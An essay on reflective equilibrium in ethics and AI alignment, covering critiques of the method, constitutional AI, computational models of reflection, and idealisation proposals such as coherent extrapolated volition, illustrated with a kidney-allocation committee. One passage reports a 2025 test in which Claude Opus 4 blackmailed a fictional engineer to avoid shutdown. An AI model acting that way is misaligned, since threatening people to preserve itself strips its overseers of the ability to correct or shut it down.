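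Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, think that critics expect too much if they want reflective equilibrium to turn any input into sensible conclusions. They discuss the gambler's fallacy, the belief that black is due after a run of reds at roulette. A gambler's rule and his bets may fit together perfectly, but if he learns probability theory, he has a reason to reject both. They add that someone who starts with bad enough judgments may never reach an equilibrium.

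The example shows how a background theory can correct a coherent mistake, but it is an easy case. Ethics has no theory as widely trusted as probability theory, so people who try to correct a prejudice this way may also disagree about the theory.

Beisbart and Brun also accept that coherence can strengthen credibility but can't create it. Suppose a principle starts with a 50 percent probability of being true, and three independent judgments all support it. If each judgment is right 60 percent of the time, the odds in favour of the principle become 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of about 77 percent. If each is right only half the time, the probability stays at 50 percent, however well the three judgments fit together. Some judgments must therefore have credibility of their own. Beisbart and Brun assume but don't prove that coherence can raise the credibility of weakly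 credible judgments enough to justify a whole moral position.

Singer suspects that the wide version of reflective equilibrium is "close to vacuous", because its defenders respond to every criticism by adding it to the list of things to think about. Thomas Scanlon admits that this is largely correct, but says the method still rules out the idea that people can declare a class of judgments justified before they start reflecting. Someone who accepts reflective equilibrium therefore can't treat a set of moral labels as fixed data.

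### Different end points

Two people who reflect equally well may reach different equilibria. Helen might settle on years of life gained, while a colleague who started with firmer convictions about equal treatment settles on a lottery. Critics, including R. M. Hare and Singer, have objected that the method makes moral justification subjective or relative.

One person can also reach different conclusions depending on the order in which she considers cases. Suppose Helen had started with a drunk driver and the pedestrian he hit, who both need the same kidney. She would probably have felt strongly that the pedestrian should get it. If she had built her principle around that case, she might have kept the idea that blame matters and decided that the climber should come second too. She could guard against this by trying different orders, but even ten cases have 3,628,800 possible orders.

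Rawls allowed that a person might have no unique reflective equilibrium. Scanlon suggests that people who disagree should look for the step where their reasoning diverged and ask whether either of them now wants to revise it. If neither does, both views may be justified. Beisbart and Brun compare this to quantum mechanics, where physicists have several rival solutions to the same problem, each with its own strengths and weaknesses. Beisbart and Brun see no need for a theory of justification that always yields a single answer.

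This is a good defence of reflective equilibrium as an account of justification. But a hospital can't apply two allocation rules to the same kidney, so a designer who finds two well-reasoned equilibria needs a fair way to choose. She can at least be more confident in verdicts that follow from both. If Helen and her colleague both refuse to count race, their agreement is a better reason for leaving race out than either view alone.

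### Monstrous equilibria

In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine someone who judges that people are morally required to kill at random from time to time. He may be calm and well informed and have nothing to gain, so Rawls's filters don't remove the judgment. He then adjusts his principles and his other judgments until they all fit together. He seems to have followed the method perfectly, but his view is still unreasonable.

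Edward (2022) replies in *Against evil reflective equilibrium* that some of Rawls's restrictions on the starting judgments protect against this. They would exclude the judgments of an enraged or confused killer. But they mostly concern the state someone is in when making a judgment, not the judgment's content, so it is hard to see how they could exclude those of a calm fanatic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another reply, in which the fanatic is like a scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism. The scientist may follow every procedure and still reach absurd conclusions, but people don't usually blame the scientific method.

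The comparison is reasonable, but making it means conceding that following the method is not enough for justification. Kelly and McGrath seem right about that. Their example of the killer, like Hare's of the fanatical Nazi, shows that a person can pass every test of coherence if he is willing to accept terrible consequences.

Such people are rare, and designers should worry more about ordinary prejudices that many participants share. Reflection can expose many of these, but a program that only finds the principles that best fit prejudiced answers may return the same prejudice in a more orderly form.

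### Reflective equilibrium in AI systems

Brophy (2025) argues in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* that AI developers already do something similar to reflective equilibrium. They start with messy human judgments, filter them, propose general principles, test the results and repeat. But he thinks the process lacks one part, the power to revise the principles.

Brophy's main example is constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. People write a list of principles, called a constitution. A language model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a principle, and rewrites it. The developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices replace some of the human ratings in later training. The model revises many answers to fit the principles but never changes a principle in response to an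 answer. Brophy says a model may still reinterpret its principles, as the US Supreme Court reinterprets a constitution without amending it.

Brophy proposes making revision work in both directions. His paper offers a philosophical framework for this but no evidence that a system trained this way behaves better. One of his motivating examples doesn't support the proposal very well. In a 2025 test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down, but its developers already had an adequate principle about blackmail and needed a model that followed it. Brophy's point about fixed constitutions also applies only within a round of training, since a company can rewrite its constitution before it trains the next model. The company's employees then do the reflecting, and the public may never see their reasons.

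In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026), researchers trained five models to reason about how to follow whatever principles a user supplies, without using human labels. On principles not seen in training, these models' answers won 82.5 to 94.7 percent of comparisons against answers from models that were only given the principles in their instructions, and 66.8 to 86.9 percent against answers from models instructed to reflect on the principles first. The improvement carried over to medical and financial principles.

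The models learn to conform to a principle and not to question it, so this method is not reflective equilibrium, despite its name. It could still help people revise their principles. Helen's committee could try a new wording on hundreds of cases in an afternoon, without paying to retrain a model, and see which results it couldn't accept.

Computer models of the full process exist too, though only on a small scale. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021), Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Brun describe a program that takes a set of sentences, the logical relations between them and a list of initial commitments. It picks the theory that best combines simplicity with fit to the commitments. Then it picks the commitments that best combine fit to the theory with faithfulness to the initial list. It repeats these two steps until nothing changes. In a simplified form, each combination of theory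 and commitments gets a score:

score = a × fit + b × simplicity + c × faithfulness

Suppose a simple principle conflicts with two of Helen's ten judgments. She can revise the two judgments, which gives a fit of 1, a simplicity of 1 and a faithfulness of 0.8. Or she can add two exceptions to the principle, which gives a fit of 1, a simplicity of 0.4 and a faithfulness of 1. If the weights a, b and c are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, revising the judgments scores 0.94 and adding exceptions scores 0.82. If the weights are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, the scores are 0.90 and 0.94, so adding exceptions scores higher. Treating all ten judgments as fixed data means allowing only combinations with a faithfulness of 1. People have to decide which weights are reasonable, although the program can calculate the consequences of any choice.

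Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests that language models could support a computational version of wide reflective equilibrium by comparing principles, inventing counterexamples and pointing out inconsistent judgments. The paper's data cover how people and models judge dilemmas when the identities of those involved change, so they don't test this suggestion. Neuman also warns that a model may write a polished compromise where people still disagree. For example, if half a committee wants to allocate kidneys by lottery and half by years of life gained, everyone could accept a paragraph about "balancing fairness and benefit" that doesn't settle which patient gets a kidney.

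Someone also has to decide whose judgments enter the process and who may revise them. Some philosophers already use survey data as a starting point. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people and those who work with them, and revised their theory of disadvantage in response. Others, such as Alice Baderin, would use the public's judgments about cases but leave the theorising to philosophers. The philosophers could reject a judgment, but should be suspicious of themselves if they keep doing so. An AI company could follow either model. Interviews are slower than ratings, but they let participants discover, as Helen did, that they no longer believe their first answer.

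### What people would want if they knew more

Reflection takes time, and a system may need to act before people have finished reflecting. Some writers therefore propose idealisation, which replaces a person's actual judgments with the ones she would make under better conditions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute that later became MIRI, made the best-known proposal of this kind in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He imagines someone choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. She guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but it is in box B. In one sense she wants box A, but a helpful assistant who knew where the diamond was would give her box B.

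Yudkowsky extends this idea to all of humanity. A superintelligent AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. It would act only where these predicted wishes largely agreed, and would give less weight to those that were confused or hard to predict. It would need less agreement to rule out an action than to take one. Yudkowsky wanted to keep programmers from imposing their own moral views on everyone else, including views that future generations might find appalling.

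On this proposal, a participant's kidney label is evidence about what she would want after reflection, not an answer the system must match. But nobody has built such a system or shown how to calculate what billions of people would want. There may not even be a single set of wishes to predict. *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”*, a 2013 forum comment, points out that a person's moral views might never settle, however long she reflects.

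Philosophers had already explored the idea behind the proposal in ideal-adviser theories, which say that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of her would want for her. Peter Railton (1986) gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear liquids instead.

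David Sobel objected in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that no adviser could know enough to compare whole lives, because she would have to know what each one is like from the inside. What an Amish farmer's life is like may depend on his knowing little about other ways of living, so an adviser who has experienced those other lives can't also experience his as he does. She could live each life in turn with no memory of the others, but she might not be able to compare them fairly once all the memories came back. She might also come to see any ordinary life as so limited that she would rather her actual self were dead, much as some people feel about living with severe brain damage.

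Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), questions whether a fully informed version of a person has the authority to advise her on what is good for her. Learning that much would change her character, so her adviser might be a very different kind of person. Suppose a shy man's adviser has lived as an explorer, a politician and a monk, and now finds quiet evenings at home unbearable. The shy man can reasonably ask why this adviser's wishes should determine what is good for him.

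These objections are weaker against modest uses of idealisation. Lonnie's adviser only has to know one medical fact, which doesn't require experiencing many different lives. But Yudkowsky's conditions require far more, and Rosati's objection applies fully to them. People who had spent centuries growing up together might care about things that would baffle or disgust people today.

### Choosing the ideal conditions

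The philosopher Joe Carlsmith presses a further problem in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021). Suppose one version of Helen spends a year alone with every medical fact about kidney patients, and another spends it living on a dialysis ward. The first decides that years gained should settle ties, and the second that waiting time should. The argument against letting idealisation settle the matter runs roughly like this:

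1. People can idealise a person's judgments in many different ways, and some of these lead to conflicting verdicts.
2. To decide which verdict to follow, one must decide which way of idealising to trust.
3. One could ask which way an idealised Helen would trust, but the Helen who read the facts may favour reading, while the Helen from the ward may favour the ward.
4. So the actual Helen, or someone acting for her, has to choose, and the choice will express values that she or they already have.

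Someone who calls the ward a better place for moral reflection because it produces sympathy has already decided that sympathy improves moral judgment. If she then cites the results as proof that sympathy matters, she is arguing in a circle. Sidgwick found a similar circle in appeals to nature, where people had to know what was reasonable before they could tell which impulses were natural.

Carlsmith thinks people can still use their present values to choose how to reflect, and can change course if they dislike where it leads. But his argument shows that idealisation doesn't spare an engineer from making value judgments, because she has to make one when she sets its conditions.

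Some grounds for revising an intuition, such as correcting a false belief, are much less contestable than others. If a woman asks for box A because she thinks it holds the diamond she wants, but the diamond is in box B, giving her box B serves an aim she already has. Similarly, suppose a participant puts former drinkers last for transplants because he believes their transplants usually fail. If that belief is false, his own reason no longer supports his verdict. A designer can correct him without deciding whether blame matters, because he never mentioned blame.

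Even factual corrections require a designer to choose which facts to present, since people can't consider them all, and how to present them. A film about one patient's dialysis may change more minds than a table of survival rates. The designer can limit the influence of her own values by starting with facts that participants say their answers depend on, and by letting people with opposing views check how she presents those facts.

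A researcher can test how a factual correction changes people's answers by giving participants the facts and asking them again, as she would to separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. But she can only predict what participants would say if they were more like the people they wish they were, because she can't question those idealized versions of them.
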